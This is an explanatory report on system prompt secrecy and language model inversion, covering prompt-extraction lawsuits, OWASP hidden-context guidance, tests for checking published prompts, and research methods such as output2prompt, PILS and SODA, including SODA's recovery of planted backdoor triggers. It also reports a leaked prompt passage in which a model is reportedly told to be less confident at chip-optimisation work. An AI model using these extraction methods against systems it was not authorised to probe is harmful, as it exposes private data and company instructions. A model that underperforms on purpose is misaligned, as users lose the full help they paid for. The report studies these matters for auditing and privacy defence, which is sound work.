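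OpenEvidence had also sued Veracity Health that June, alleging that Veracity had put more than 600 carefully chosen questions to the chatbot and used the answers to build an imitation. This technique, which lawyers call model extraction, copies a model's behaviour without recovering its hidden instructions. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection, Model Extraction*, OpenEvidence brought contract, false advertising and unfair competition claims, but no trade secret claim. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence's lawyers told the court of a settlement in a letter filed on 31 October 2025.

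The Doximity case went furthest. OpenEvidence's lead lawyer, Stephen Broome, argued in *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* that the facts might be new but the law had long protected computer code. Doximity's side replied that the prompt could not be a secret if anyone could ask for it. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade secret and copyright claims, so the court never had to decide whether this kind of questioning is improper. Steptoe notes that the defendants admitted causing queries about a system prompt to be sent to the chatbot. That is not an admission that they received the prompt or broke the law.

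Doximity's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its financial filings, reports that on 22 January 2026 the judge dismissed OpenEvidence's claim that Doximity had interfered with its property but let its other claims, including breach of contract, proceed. The judge also let all of Doximity's counterclaims proceed. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* records that Doximity and Pathway had accused OpenEvidence of a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation". At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the judge made no findings about what either company had done. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported on 20 October 2026 that the companies had settled.

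The three suits therefore show that companies value their prompts enough to sue over them, but none produced a finding that anyone had obtained one. They also show how the spread of inversion tools could weaken legal protection. A trade secret must not be easy to discover by proper means, and its owner must take reasonable steps to guard it. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, argue that AI is unsettling both conditions. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University gave Bloomberg Law an older example. In 1970 an American court held that photographing a rival's half-built plant from an aircraft could be improper, partly because guarding against it would have been expensive. Today anyone can look at a site on Google Earth.

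Contract claims lasted longer than trade secret claims, and Steptoe advises AI companies to ban prompt injection and reverse engineering in their terms of use. Such a ban applies equally to competitors and outside auditors. It also does little to protect the customer's husband, because a thief with a copied database has usually not agreed to those terms.

### The thief's many chances

People who worry about privacy often argue that even a poor inversion tool helps thieves more than auditors. An auditor needs to recover one particular message she is authorised to read, such as the one behind a disputed refusal. A thief can try every record in a stolen database and profit from the few he recovers. If a tool recovers 1% of messages word for word, the auditor has a 1% chance of getting the message she needs, but a thief with 200,000 embeddings can expect to recover 2,000.

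The thief's expected profit is *N*(*pv* − *c*) − *F*, where *N* is the number of records, *p* the share that the tool recovers, *v* the value of a recovered record, *c* the cost of trying one and *F* the cost of getting started. A large database makes the theft worthwhile only if *pv* is greater than *c*; if it is smaller, more records mean a larger loss. The argument is therefore strongest for copied databases and leaked caches, which a thief can work through cheaply on his own machines. It is weaker when every attempt requires paid queries to a provider that may notice them.

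The thief must also be able to tell which recovered messages are correct. If the tool returns a fluent message for each of 200,000 records and only 1% are right, he has 2,000 true messages mixed with 198,000 false ones. If he has the same model, he can check a candidate message against a leaked hidden state, but he can't do the same with a chatbot's reply.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart gave an example of an inversion method that identifies few people but is dangerous because its identifications are reliable. They examined a model built from a survey that asked Americans how they liked their steak and whether they had ever cheated on a partner. With access to the model's internals, their method was only a few percentage points more accurate overall than assuming that nobody had cheated. But it identified about a fifth of the people who had, without wrongly accusing anyone. The overall accuracy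 would have reassured a company, even though a blackmailer would have needed only those correct identifications.

Having many records also helps a thief less when failures have a common cause. If a tool recovers short messages but never long ones, a thief with a database of long messages will recover none of them, however many there are. And a large database doesn't help a thief who wants one particular person's secret. A stalker, or a husband looking for his wife's messages to a divorce lawyer, has the same single chance as the auditor.

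Auditors often need more than a successful guess. A regulator who uses a recovered message to accuse the insurer must show that it is the original, while a blackmailer only needs the victim to recognise it. Partial recovery can also be more useful to the blackmailer, because a name and a diagnosis are enough to do harm but may not explain why a chatbot refused a claim.

The asymmetry largely disappears for system prompts, because an auditor and a competitor can both question the chatbot repeatedly about the same instructions and compare the answers.

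## The case for publishing system prompts and keeping secrets out of them

The insurer can't count on hiding its system prompt from people who can question its chatbot, so supporters of publication conclude that it should stop trying. If the insurer published the prompt and kept passwords, customer records and confidential policies out of it, auditors wouldn't need to recover it and thieves would gain nothing by doing so.

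### What belongs in a system prompt

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, already held part of this view in 2025. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, it warned developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep passwords and other credentials out of it.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list for language model applications in August 2026 and widened this entry, now called Hidden Context Exposure. Hidden context is everything an application gives the model without showing the user. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* lists the system prompt, text retrieved from company documents, and descriptions of the tools the model can call. *Hidden Context Exposure* (Eric, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese developers' forum, explains that the entry also covers working out the meaning of the hidden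 text without getting its exact words. OWASP advises developers to assume users may discover hidden context, and not to rely on it alone to enforce a policy or decide who may do what.

Suppose the insurer lets its chatbot pay small claims and instructs it in the prompt never to pay more than £200. A persistent customer may still talk the chatbot into paying £2,000. If the payment software itself rejects anything above £200, that payment will fail whatever the chatbot agrees to, even if the customer knows the limit. The insurer could protect the goodwill fund more simply, by leaving it out of the prompt and having staff deal with hardship cases, because a chatbot that has never received any text about the fund can't reveal it.

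Moving a secret to another part of the hidden context does not help. Eric wrote a fictional company policy and placed it in turn in the system prompt, in a block labelled as developer instructions, in a retrieved document and in the description of a tool. In 20 ordinary conversations, Gemma 4, an open Google model, never mentioned the policy. When Eric asked for it, the model revealed at least two of its three facts in 19 of 20 attempts. Ten replies contained the policy's secret code exactly as written. In nine others the model had added formatting characters, so a filter looking for exact matches would have missed them. The results show that labelling a text as internal doesn't make the model keep it secret, though 20 attempts on one model are not enough to estimate how often a large commercial chatbot would fail.

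OWASP's advice would suit a company that keeps its prompt private and would lose little if it leaked. A further argument for publishing is that outsiders have good reasons to read the prompt. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the prompts of two versions of Anthropic's Claude and used the changes to follow the company's design decisions. Much of what readers find is mundane. For example, both prompts include an instruction never to use bullet points when declining a task, because the extra care softens the blow.

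### What Anthropic and xAI publish

Anthropic began publishing Claude's system prompts in August 2024, a step that experts broadly welcomed, according to ITPro. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the pages for current models give only one version of the core prompt, which Claude uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions used in other chats, including all chats with web search turned on.

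xAI keeps a public repository of prompts for its Grok chat assistant and for the Grok account on X. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the files as templates, which the company's software completes when someone uses the chatbot. xAI has used the repository to show how it corrected a fault. As Willison (2025) recorded, Grok 4 had been searching for Elon Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, and xAI changed the prompts and posted the details.

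The repository has not always been complete. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI quoted an instruction that it said was partly to blame, and Willison noticed that the instruction was missing from the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand. Willison suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use, so that no one has to remember to do it.

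### The Fable 5.2 leak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and a text presented as the model's full running prompt soon appeared online. The text had 953,659 characters, compared with 31,881 in the version Anthropic had published, according to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article reports no confirmation from Anthropic that the text is genuine.

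These figures make Anthropic look more secretive than it is. About 330,000 of the characters describe 128 tools, and another 428,000 make up 44 skills, which are manuals for specific tasks such as booking a restaurant table by phone. Together these account for about four-fifths of the text. 凤凰网 also reports that the text came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the published prompt is for the general chat apps, so the two may not be versions of the same document.

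Claude probably doesn't read the whole text in every conversation either. The text would come to about 240,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so sending that much text once would cost a developer about $1.90, before any discount for repeated text. It would make more sense for Claude to open a manual only when a task needs it.

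That still leaves about 196,000 characters of rules on behaviour, memory and safety, six times as much as Anthropic published. If they are genuine, some of them matter to users. One rule forbids Claude to save a user's salary, diagnosis or identity number in its long-term memory unless asked, and someone asking about a husband's epilepsy might want to know that. Programmers who pay for help optimising code for AI chips would want to know about another passage, which reportedly states that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's skill at this work and tells the model to be less confident about it.

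The gap between leaked and published prompts also seems to be widening. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) compared a leaked prompt of about 275,000 characters for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with a published prompt of about 27,000. The published share therefore fell from about a tenth to about a thirtieth in a little over two months, mostly because the newer text describes many more tools and skills.

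### What US agencies accept as disclosure

US Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. The order also tells officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

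The guidance that followed in December, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), lets a company win a contract without showing a system prompt. Agencies must ask for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report biased outputs. System prompts are included only in an optional tier of requests, for agencies that decide they need more information. These agencies can also ask a company that resells someone else's model what instructions it has added, which matters because a deployer's prompt can change a model's behaviour as much as the developer's can.

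Agencies have begun to work with the guidance, and the Department of Energy (2026) cited it in a letter in May. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. When an agency asks for a prompt, the supplier shows it to the agency, but the guidance doesn't require either of them to publish it.

### Objections to publishing

Rivals could copy a published prompt. People already sell good prompts in online marketplaces, and *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2025) treats system prompts as worth protecting because they often contain business logic and sensitive information. Publication would also end any trade-secret claim over the prompt, like the one OpenEvidence made against Pathway. A large developer could withstand this because its advantage lies in the model, but a small company whose whole product is a clever prompt on a rented model would lose much more.

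But secrecy offers such a company little protection. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that system prompts are easy to extract and that attackers could get around every existing safeguard. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), telling a chatbot to guard its prompt also makes it evasive with honest users without stopping a determined questioner. The company would do better to build its advantage into software and data that the model never receives, though not every product allows this.

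*Prompt Obfuscation* instead proposes replacing the prompt with an unreadable version that has the same effect on the model, much like the "evil twins" that Melamed and colleagues found. If companies adopted this widely, readers would learn nothing from a published prompt, and a regulator would have to judge the chatbot by its behaviour alone.

Publishing a prompt also shows attackers what a chatbot will refuse and where its rules have gaps. OWASP accepts that someone who discovers a prompt can use it to prepare other attacks. Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed a similar worry about ciphers in 1883, arguing that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. His principle applies only partly to prompts, because a prompt has no key and clever wording may get around a rule written in ordinary language. Some rules also work only while they are secret. If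 the insurer announced that it never asks for receipts on claims under £50, it would soon receive many claims just below that amount. It should keep a rule like that in its claims software, where the chatbot can't access it.

Regulators may not like this solution, because once the insurer has moved everything sensitive out of its prompt, it can publish the prompt and still keep the goodwill fund hidden. Nobody would have reason to fight over the prompt, but a regulator who wanted to know about the fund would have to go through the insurer's files.

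People might also trust the wrong text, because a supposed leak may be invented and a genuine one goes out of date when the company changes the prompt. This is more a reason to publish official prompts than to withhold them, since a dated official text gives readers something to compare a leak with. Readers still need a way to check the official text, as the missing Grok instruction shows.

### Checking that a published prompt is in use

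*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for developers who suspect that another company's product runs on their prompt. An auditor can also use it to check a chatbot against its published instructions, without recovering the chatbot's actual prompt. She puts the same questions many times to the insurer's chatbot and to a copy of the same model running the published prompt, then uses the test to compare the two sets of replies.

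She converts each reply into an embedding, averages the embeddings in each group and measures the cosine similarity of the two averages. Even identical prompts would give slightly different averages, because models choose their words partly at random. To find out how much difference to expect from chance, she shuffles the replies to each question between the two groups and measures the similarity again. She repeats this many times and calculates

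*p* = (number of shuffles with averages at least as far apart as the real ones) ÷ (total number of shuffles)

If the chatbot runs on the published prompt, shuffling replies between the two groups should make little difference to the gap between their averages. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, *p* is 0.003 and the prompts probably differ.

The auditor chooses in advance how often she is willing to accuse an honest company. With the usual threshold of 5%, the test wrongly finds a difference in about one in 20 cases where the prompts are the same, so a regulator who tested 200 honest companies would wrongly suspect about ten. The chance of passing a chatbot that runs on another prompt depends on how much the prompts differ and how many replies the auditor collects. Levin and colleagues found that the test reliably separated clearly different prompts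 and could also detect small changes in wording if it had enough replies.

A pass is still weak evidence that nothing is hidden. An instruction about the goodwill fund might affect only the replies to customers in financial difficulty, and if the auditor asked only about lost luggage, the two groups would look alike. She has to choose questions whose answers would be changed by the instruction she suspects, so she still needs to know what to look for.

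A failed test can also mislead, because the auditor needs the same version of the model and everything else that the chatbot receives. Someone who ran Anthropic's published prompt on a rented copy of Claude and compared it with the Claude app would probably find a difference even if the prompt were accurate, because the app may add tools, search results and memories. Nor does a difference show that the prompt is responsible, rather than a different model. *We Fed Claude Code's System Prompt to GPT*, a vendor's article based on 5,660 requests, describes a test that gave the prompts of two coding tools to other models and compared the models' supposedly random choices with and without them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, rose as high as 0.46, which the vendor would normally take as a sign of a different model.

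The test therefore works better on a simple product like the insurer's chatbot, which has a short prompt and a known model, than on a large chat app. Even with the simple product, a failed test is best treated as a reason to ask the company for its records.

### Data that publication does not protect

Publishing the prompt does not protect the customer who wrote about her husband's epilepsy, because the chatbot still needs her message and perhaps her policy record. The insurer can have its software fetch only the logged-in customer's record, so that anyone who gets the chatbot to reveal its context sees only their own details. That precaution does not help if hidden states leak or somebody copies the database of embeddings. It also does not protect the people in the training data, whose words a model may repeat whether or not the system prompt is published.

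## How much of a hidden prompt can be recovered from outputs

Researchers have been trying since 2023 to reconstruct a model's hidden input from its output, whether that input is an instruction like the insurer's or a message like the customer's. Their tools recover nearly every input in some experiments and nearly none in others, depending mostly on the input's length and whether the tool has access to log-probabilities or only text.

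### Why probabilities carry traces of the prompt

All of a model's next-token probabilities come from a single hidden state that depends on the entire input, so even a prediction of one word can carry information about the whole prompt. Nazir and colleagues showed how much of that hidden state the probabilities preserve.

The log-probability of token *i* is its logit minus a term that sums over the whole vocabulary:

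log *p<sub>i</sub>* = ℓ*<sub>i</sub>* − log Σ*<sub>j</sub>* exp(ℓ*<sub>j</sub>*)

The second term is the same for every token, so subtracting one log-probability from another removes it:

log *p<sub>i</sub>* − log *p<sub>k</sub>* = ℓ*<sub>i</sub>* − ℓ*<sub>k</sub>* = (*w<sub>i</sub>* − *w<sub>k</sub>*) · *h*

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the row of the matrix *W* that belongs to token *i*, and *h* is the hidden state. Each difference is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, with fixed weights. If *h* contains *D* numbers, *D* suitable differences are enough to determine it, because they give *D* equations in *D* unknowns. All the other probabilities then follow, so a model's predictions occupy a space with only as many dimensions as its hidden state. GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state has an estimated 4,600 or so numbers, so about 4,600 of its 100,277 probabilities contain as much information as the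 full list.

Someone who doesn't have *W* can solve these equations only for *h* multiplied by an unknown matrix. This doesn't much hinder a tool that learns from examples, because the matrix is the same in all of them.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always lead to different hidden states, so a complete and precise set of output probabilities should fit only one prompt. Finding that prompt is hard because there are far too many possibilities to try. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different ten-token inputs. Researchers have either trained a second model to guess the prompt or searched for an input that reproduces the observed output.

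### Training a model to guess the prompt

Morris and colleagues published the first tool for recovering prompts from probabilities in 2023. They ran 2.33 million prompts through Llama 2 and recorded the 32,000 next-token probabilities for each one. They then trained T5, a small Google language model, to reconstruct the prompts from those probabilities. T5 exactly reproduced 26.6% of the prompts it had not seen before when using probabilities from the basic 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and 23.4% when using those from the chat version.

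The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, which made them easier to guess. With the chat version, the rate fell to 8.2% for a separate set of programming tasks and 6.6% for prompts from an Anthropic dataset.

Many of the failed reconstructions were close, but the tool had particular trouble with proper names. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck had won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. The tool recovered the form of the question but substituted J. D. Salinger and *The Catcher in the Rye*. An investigator who saw only the reconstruction would have no reason to doubt it. In a customer's message, the tool may replace the most sensitive word, such as a name or diagnosis, with a plausible guess.

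Morris and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from a single text reply and got no exact matches. They concluded that a company could protect its prompts completely by returning only text and always choosing the most probable token.

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) presented output2prompt, a tool that infers a prompt from the text of many replies to it. The tool encodes each reply separately, then combines the encodings to write a single prompt. With 64 replies per prompt, it exactly recovered 21.1% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat, almost as many as Morris and colleagues had recovered from probabilities. It recovered 41.0% of prompts to the basic version of Llama 2. Using 256 replies brought almost no further improvement.

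The 64 replies differed because the model chose its words partly at random. A model that always chose the most probable token would have given the same reply 64 times, so this experiment did not test the protection that Morris and colleagues recommended. A later search method still recovered some short inputs when tested against that protection.

Output2prompt was also better at recovering meaning than wording. For the prompt "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?", it produced a request for the name of the Japanese god of the sea in Shinto. Its exact-match rate was close to zero on two other collections of prompts. It recovered 9.0% of prompts exactly from GPT-3.5's replies without retraining. This is lower than for Llama 2, but it shows that different models' replies contain similar clues about their prompts.

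The insurer's customer, however, received only one reply, so the experiment says more about system prompts than about private messages.

In 2025, Nazir and colleagues returned to using probabilities. They compressed each prediction to the size of the hidden state, which made it practical to use the predictions for many successive tokens of a reply. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 compressed predictions would require fewer log-probabilities than one full prediction. Their tool, PILS, recovered 51.1% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat, up from the previous best of 23.4%. On programming tasks it recovered 60.5%, compared with 16.9% for output2prompt.

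Nearly all the improvement came from reading more of the reply. With only one prediction, PILS recovered 24.3% of prompts, about the same as the older tool. Later predictions help because a model often returns to parts of the prompt as it writes. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable only when the model was about to write "fear".

PILS did less well on a newer model. It recovered 32.6% of prompts to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, compared with 45.4% for Llama 2 Chat with the same number of predictions. The gap was wider on programming tasks, at 21.6% compared with 56.7%. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 was harder to invert because it was trained more thoroughly in safety and following instructions.

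All of these models are now old and small. The 51% figure shows that log-probabilities can expose a great deal, but it can't be used as an estimate for a current commercial model. The lower result for Llama 3 suggests that newer models may leak less to this kind of tool, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Size alone may not protect a prompt, since Morris and colleagues found that small and large versions of GPT-2 were about equally easy to invert.

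### Searching for the exact input

SODA, the method that Skapars and colleagues developed in *GPT, But Backwards*, doesn't learn to guess prompts from examples. It uses the model's weights to search for an input that reproduces the observed output. The searcher chooses an input length, and the method begins with an equal blend of every token in the vocabulary at each position. It repeatedly adjusts these blends to reduce

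Φ(*x′*) = Σ*<sub>i</sub>* *d*( *p*(· | *x′*, *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>), *p*(· | *x*, *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>) )

Here *x* is the true input, *x′* is the candidate and *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub> is the output before token *i*. The function *d* measures how far the candidate's probabilities are from the observed ones. The method regularly replaces each blend with its strongest token and checks whether the total distance for the resulting text is zero. If it is, the search has almost certainly found the original input.

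Skapars and colleagues tested SODA mainly on sequences of random tokens. Knowing the language or what people usually ask doesn't help in guessing random tokens, so any success had to come from the output. Given the log-probabilities for one output token, SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of inputs one to ten tokens long, compared with 19.7% for the best rival method.

That average covers a steep fall with length, and it comes from TinyStories-33M, a tiny model built to write children's stories. The fall began sooner in larger models:

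| Exact match by input length | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 100% | 99.4% | 95.9% | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 99.6% | 74.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% | 0% |

The number of parameters does not fully explain these differences. GPT-2 XL was easier to invert than a Qwen-2.5 model a third its size. Qwen's vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's, so the search has many more possible tokens to consider at each position.

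Ordinary language was easier to recover than random tokens. SODA recovered 95.7% of short passages from children's stories and 87.6% of short passages from Reddit. It recovered some passages of up to 17 tokens by starting the search from 100 different points. One of these was "But I was hoping some people more knowledgeable than myself could help".

The customer's message is only about 16 tokens long, but the insurer's system prompt comes before it and adds about 20 more. Someone who already knew the system prompt could hold it fixed and search only for the message. Anyone else would have to recover both, and many real system prompts run to thousands of tokens.

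SODA did far worse without log-probabilities. Without them, it can only search for an input that would make the model produce the observed text, and many inputs may do that. Given 25 tokens of text, it recovered 3.6% of the random inputs, while the next-best method recovered 1.7%. The model in this test returned only text and always chose the most probable token, so those two restrictions do not protect every prompt.

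### Backdoor triggers and private details

Skapars and colleagues tried SODA on a 1.4-billion-parameter model in which the organisers of a public competition had planted backdoors. SODA found six triggers, exactly those the organisers had planted, each in fewer than 1,000 steps. Four were strings of five unrelated words and two looked like passwords. The triggers set off behaviour such as writing a command that would wipe a disk.

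This is good evidence for the auditors' case, since trigger phrases are often short and a defender who has the model also has its weights. But the search started from the harmful outputs and their log-probabilities, which an auditor examining an unfamiliar model usually lacks. Skapars and colleagues also call their experiment preliminary, so an auditor cannot infer from six successes how many triggers the method would miss.

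The privacy experiment used 5,000 invented messages of 15 to 24 tokens, containing names, addresses, card numbers and other personal details. SODA recovered no message in full. It put 139 of about 20,300 private tokens (0.7%) in their correct positions, and recovered ordinary tokens about four times as often. Private details are hard to recover because they are unusual, which is also why they identify people.

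A token may also be only part of a detail, so although the 139 tokens included nine from passwords and 15 from identity card numbers, SODA did not necessarily recover nine passwords or 15 card numbers. Skapars and colleagues conclude that only someone with a large collection of outputs would pose a threat. Even that person would have trouble using the results, because they could not tell from a reconstruction with one correct surname and 20 wrong tokens which token was right.

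### Testing whether a model could have produced a text

Skapars and colleagues propose that when someone accuses a company's model of writing an offensive sentence, the company use SODA to look for an input that would have produced it. If the company has log-probabilities to match, finding such an input is strong evidence. In tests with log-probabilities for several output tokens, SODA never returned a false match.

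A failed search is harder to interpret. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps. Skapars and colleagues infer that, after a failure, the company can be 90% confident that the text did not come from a four-token input. But 90% is the chance that SODA finds such an input if one exists. The chance that one exists after a failed search also depends on how likely it was before the search.

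If *q* is the probability, before the search, that a four-token input exists, and *r* is the share of existing inputs that the search finds, then

*P*(input exists | search fails) = *q*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)]

If the search finds such an input 90% of the time when one exists (*r* = 0.9), and the chance beforehand that one exists is even, the chance that one exists despite the failed search is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. If other evidence had already made it 90% likely that one existed, the result is 0.09 ÷ 0.19, or about 47%, so the company would have almost an even chance of being wrong if it concluded that there was no such input.

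On TinyStories, SODA's longer, full search finds 99.4% of four-token inputs, which would reduce the 47% to about 5%. But this result covers only four-token inputs, so the company would have to repeat the search for every plausible length. The search finds fewer inputs as they get longer, which makes a failed search weaker evidence.

The more serious difficulty is that the accuser will usually publish only words. The company has the original log-probabilities only if its model produced the sentence and it kept a record, in which case it could check the record instead. Given 50 tokens of text and no log-probabilities, a short search found 16.5% of inputs that were one to three tokens long. If the company had put the chance that such an input existed at 50%, a failed search would lower it only to about 46%.

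Finding an input that produces the output is also weaker evidence of the original prompt when the output is text. When the search had five tokens to match, 79% of the inputs it returned were not the original. That share fell to 15% with 25 tokens and to zero with 50. A different input shows only that the model could have produced the sentence, which is rarely disputed, since a person can often get a chatbot to produce a sentence by asking it to repeat it.

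### One reply to a private message

The most realistic test of a user's privacy gives the tool a single reply. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* describes such a test from November 2025. Its method, Inv²A, trains a small encoder to turn a reply into a set of vectors, then passes them to the model under investigation so that it will write out the prompt. The idea is that a model that has learned to answer questions has already learned much of what it needs to recover questions from answers.

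Across eight collections of prompts to Llama 2 Chat, Inv²A recovered 10.4% of the prompts exactly, while output2prompt recovered 4.0%. Output2prompt reached 21.1% when given 64 replies to each prompt, although that test also used different collections of prompts. Inv²A needs the model's weights, so it would suit a participant in a computation shared by several parties, but not an outsider querying a closed commercial model.

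*PTP* reports a newer method that needs neither weights nor log-probabilities. It uses a small model trained to predict text backwards, from the last token of a reply to the first token of the prompt. The paper gives an "exact" score of 64.8% and a token F1 of 63.6% for one-reply tests on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Every exact match has a token F1 of 100%, so the average token F1 can't be lower than the exact-match rate. The "exact" score must therefore measure something else, so it isn't comparable with the exact-match rates of other tools.

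Token F1 is still useful for comparisons within an experiment. PTP's 63.6% was about three times the best score for output2prompt. When the replies came from Llama 2 instead, PTP's token F1 fell to 12%. PTP may be a real advance for recovering short prompts from a model the investigator can query freely in advance. But the evidence so far comes from a very small model and 100 test prompts.

### Recovering system prompts

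Researchers have found the exact wording of system prompts harder to recover than that of user prompts. System prompts are longer and more detailed, which seems to outweigh the advantage that repeated questioning should give.

Zhang and colleagues trained a version of output2prompt on GPT-3.5's answers to ordinary questions, such as requests to describe itself. On artificial system prompts, its token F1 was 73.8%, and GPT-4o rated 99% of the recovered prompts as probably able to make a chatbot behave like the original. On 29 real system prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, token F1 fell to 37.6% and the share GPT-4o rated this way fell to 65.5%.

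The artificial prompts were probably too easy to recover. GPT-3.5 had written them from the names and descriptions of real chatbots, in a standard format and at a standard length. A model that saw only the name and description might have reproduced much of the text. The tool had also learned to write about 200 tokens whatever the length of the original, so it compressed prompts averaging 433 tokens into about 204 and left out much of the detail.

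Even with log-probabilities, PILS reached a token F1 of only 34.1% on the store's prompts, about the same as output2prompt on the same model. Additional training on 50 similar prompts raised this to 43.7%. Inv²A recovered only two of 500 artificial system prompts exactly (0.4%), although GPT-4o gave its reconstructions a similarity score of 94.2%.

The 94.2% matters more to a competitor who wants to copy a chatbot. A regulator investigating the insurer needs to know whether the prompt contains one particular sentence about the goodwill fund. A reconstruction could omit that sentence and still describe the insurer's assistant well and get a high similarity score.

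An instruction may also have no effect on the answers that the tool is given. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that acts as a historian until the user enters a secret word, then becomes an expert on future technology. Their tool would recover only the instruction to act as a historian.

Questioning a chatbot about its instructions has worked much better than reconstructing them from ordinary answers. Yang, Zeng and colleagues obtained system prompts from more than 80% of 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms (*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, 2026). *Just Ask* (2026) concludes that current technology can't keep such prompts secret. Yang and colleagues counted a prompt as genuine if its developer confirmed it, or if the application gave consistent versions in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers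 agreed. The second test is weaker, because a chatbot could invent the same instructions repeatedly.

System prompts are harder to recover from more complex products. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found that an existing extraction method did worse when system prompts were longer and more structured, and when the product showed only a final answer instead of the model's raw text. They developed a method that did better under these conditions, so the added complexity does not prevent recovery.

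### What each level of access reveals

The results above come from different models, prompts and methods, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of access. Skapars and colleagues ran one experiment that does. They used SODA on the same small model, with random inputs of one to three tokens, and changed only how much of the output it could see:

| What the tool sees for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
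|---|---|---|---|
| The text only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| The text and the top score | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| The top five scores | 19.5% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| The top ten scores | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |

All 50,257 scores (logits) for a single output token were enough to recover 99.9% of the inputs. Adding one number to each word of a long reply raised the rate from 16.7% to 69.0%. The percentages in this table are exact matches, and they apply only to very short inputs and someone who has the model's weights. Even so, a provider that returns a few log-probabilities can't assume that it has withheld most of the useful information.

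*What do your logits know?* (2026) similarly reports that the top 20 logits still carried information about details of the input that the question was not about. Training on as few as 100 examples was enough to predict these details better than chance. This is much easier than recovering a whole prompt, but a thief may want only one detail.

When only the output text is available, recovery depends on how many values the secret could have. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt contained a PIN with 10,000 possible values. The model produced about 20 outputs on unrelated topics, which the researchers filtered strictly. By adding up small differences in how likely these outputs were under different PINs, they identified the right PIN in 24 of 50 cases and had it among their top five guesses in 36.

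Identifying one PIN among 10,000 takes about 13 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 10,000 ≈ 13.3), while identifying ten random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary takes about 156. Text that reveals almost nothing about a long message may therefore still give away a short secret, if the searcher knows where to look and can compute how likely each output would be. The same applies to a password or a yes-or-no fact about a customer.

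The amount of leakage also depends on the kind of output. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that requests for lists and grids of numbers caused the most leakage, while conversational and open-ended requests caused no detectable leakage in any model tested. The insurer's customer asked for advice in ordinary language, so the reply she received probably gave away less than a list of numbers would have.

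An outsider who had only that one reply could infer that she had asked about a diagnosis and a journey. No published result suggests that the outsider could reliably identify her husband's illness or recover her exact words. An outsider who can question the chatbot freely could probably recover the general content of the insurer's system prompt, and quite possibly its wording. A regulator who obtains a prompt this way would still need the insurer's files to prove that it is complete.

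Someone who also has log-probabilities, but not the weights, has a realistic chance of recovering a short, fairly typical prompt given to the kinds of small model that researchers have tested. With the weights as well, an investigator can recover inputs of a few tokens almost every time and check that the result is correct, so finding trigger phrases is the most promising use of inversion. Longer messages remain largely out of reach even with this access.

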